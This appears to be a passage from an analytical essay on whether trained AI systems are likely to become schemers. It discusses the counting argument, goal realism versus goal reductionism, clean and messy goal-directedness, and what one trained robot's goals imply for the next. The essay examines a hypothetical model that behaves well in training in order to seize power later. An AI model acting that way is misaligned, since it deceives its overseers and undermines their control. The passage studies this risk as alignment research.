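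The CoinRun results suggest that training does favour some goals strongly. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter noted that an enormous number of strange goals would fit levels in which the coin moved 2 per cent of the time, but the agents mostly learned to collect the coin. Another replied that this is little evidence about scheming, because a capable schemer would do well in training whatever its goal by deciding to behave, and the CoinRun agents couldn't do that.

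Carlsmith replied that a count can be reasonable even when a similar count has failed. Suppose a man ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We would think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If we then learned that he had spent another afternoon playing golf, although the city had many more cinemas than golf courses, we wouldn't change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorise wouldn't show that they don't scheme, unless whatever prevents memorising also prevents scheming. This is a fair defence of keeping an open mind, but we know what a restaurant is and roughly how people choose one, and we have no comparable list of goals.

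### Goal realism

Belrose and Pope consider a way to rescue the counting argument, based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that we may apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could spread our probability over goals without also spreading it over functions, and the parody about addition would fail. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism", and they defend "goal reductionism" instead, on which an AI learns many heuristics for different situations and people describe the resulting behaviour in terms of goals. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback, since anyone who rejects the principle of indifference has already rejected the counting argument.

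One of their arguments is that a network with a separate "goal slot", whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same, would have to store information useful for goals it doesn't have. Training on a particular task rewards specialisation instead.

In another hypothetical example, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. It has an explicit objective and searches for plans that satisfy it, but we would predict its behaviour poorly if we assumed that it wants to avoid lawsuits. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that exploits quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

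Two such hospital systems, from different training runs, could contain identical classifiers and still behave very differently because different language models supplied their plans. If a shared goal is supposed to help us predict what both systems will do, it has to involve more than a shared inner objective.

Belrose and Pope's last argument draws on Fodor, a realist about beliefs and desires, who argued that natural selection couldn't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because in the wild the two kinds of frog eat the same things. Belrose and Pope take this as a reason to doubt that the frog has a goal with such precise content. They say selection only has to produce animals that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

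That may be true of frogs, but goal misgeneralisation is still a problem, because it concerns situations that training left out. A frog placed among black pellets will either snap at them or not, whether or not there is a fact about what it was aiming at before. Belrose and Pope themselves say that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. If so, reductionists also need to know about behaviour outside training, and they give up only the idea that something called a goal explains it.

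### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. In his terms, a system has clean goal-directedness if its goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that changing the goal would redirect the same abilities. The flight assistant is a clear example, since changing three numbers would make it look for different flights. In a system with messy goal-directedness, what looks like pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are abilities or beliefs. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction. He thinks of it as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle.

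To show how values and abilities can mix, he describes two equally strong and intelligent men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. If models are like this, a schemer might perform worse in training than a model that cares about its task, and training would tend to favour the model that cares.

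Carlsmith also suspects that scheming requires a cleaner kind of goal than most tasks do. A helpful assistant can get much of its reward through good habits, whereas a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will serve its goal later, and it has to be ready to stop when the time comes. But he doesn't think messiness rules out scheming, since humans are messy and also seek power. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he added that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. Someone who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it.

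### If goals form families

The strict counting argument fails if goals are families of overlapping dispositions. It compares the number of goals that lead to scheming with the number that don't, and both numbers would depend on where someone drew the boundaries, just as the number of dock-seekers depended on how many tests a robot had to pass.

We can restate the hazy version without counting goals by asking what share of training runs would produce a model that behaves well in training and seizes power once it can do so safely. This is a question about dispositions, and it has an answer for a given training procedure even if nobody can list the goals involved. But we can't infer that share from the number of goals we can describe. In the maze, one agent in 512 strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line, and nobody could have worked that out by counting colours and shapes.

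The family view also makes scheming a more demanding hypothesis. A robot can count as a dock-seeker even if it gives up when the route is blocked, but scheming depends on keeping the same aim from training until long afterwards. A model that pursued power only in some situations would therefore be a poor schemer. The counting argument now gives us only a reason not to dismiss scheming without evidence. To estimate how likely scheming is, we would need to know what training favours.

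### What one trained system tells us about the next

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robots examine robot A thoroughly and conclude that it seeks the lamp. They are about to train robot B with a new seed. Let p be the share of runs that produce lamp-seekers. If n independent runs have all done so, the values of p that remain plausible at the usual 95 per cent level are those for which:

pⁿ ≥ 0.05

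After one run, p could be as low as 5 per cent. After ten matching runs it is at least 74 per cent, and raising that minimum to 95 per cent takes 59 matching runs. Examining A more closely doesn't change these figures, although it may reveal a reason to expect B to be similar, such as a feature of the training levels that would push any network towards the lamp. Whether a run counts as matching depends on what a goal is.

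If the goal is a particular internal feature, the developers know what to look for in B, but they can't assume it is there without looking. If they find it, and it has the same effect on behaviour, they can reasonably expect the repair that worked on A to work on B. The search will be easier if A and B were fine-tuned from one base model, but the developers will then learn less from a match about robots trained from scratch.

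If the goal is a functional role, B may fill it with a different circuit. Once tests show that B has a state that responds to lamps and steers it towards them, the developers can expect B to go round a barrier to reach one, as A does. They shouldn't expect it to share A's odd habit of circling when it sees two lamps, or to respond to the same edit.

If the goal is a family of dispositions, A's test results give only a rough idea of how likely B is to pass the same tests, even if B is also a lamp-seeker. B will probably pass many of the tests that A passed, but perhaps not the one that matters most to the developers. They would do better to run a few important tests on many robots than to run every test on A.

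If a goal is a pattern that helps an observer predict behaviour, "B seeks the lamp" is a new prediction, and A's record is one reason for making it. To test the prediction, the developers have to put B in a room where the lamp and the dock are apart.
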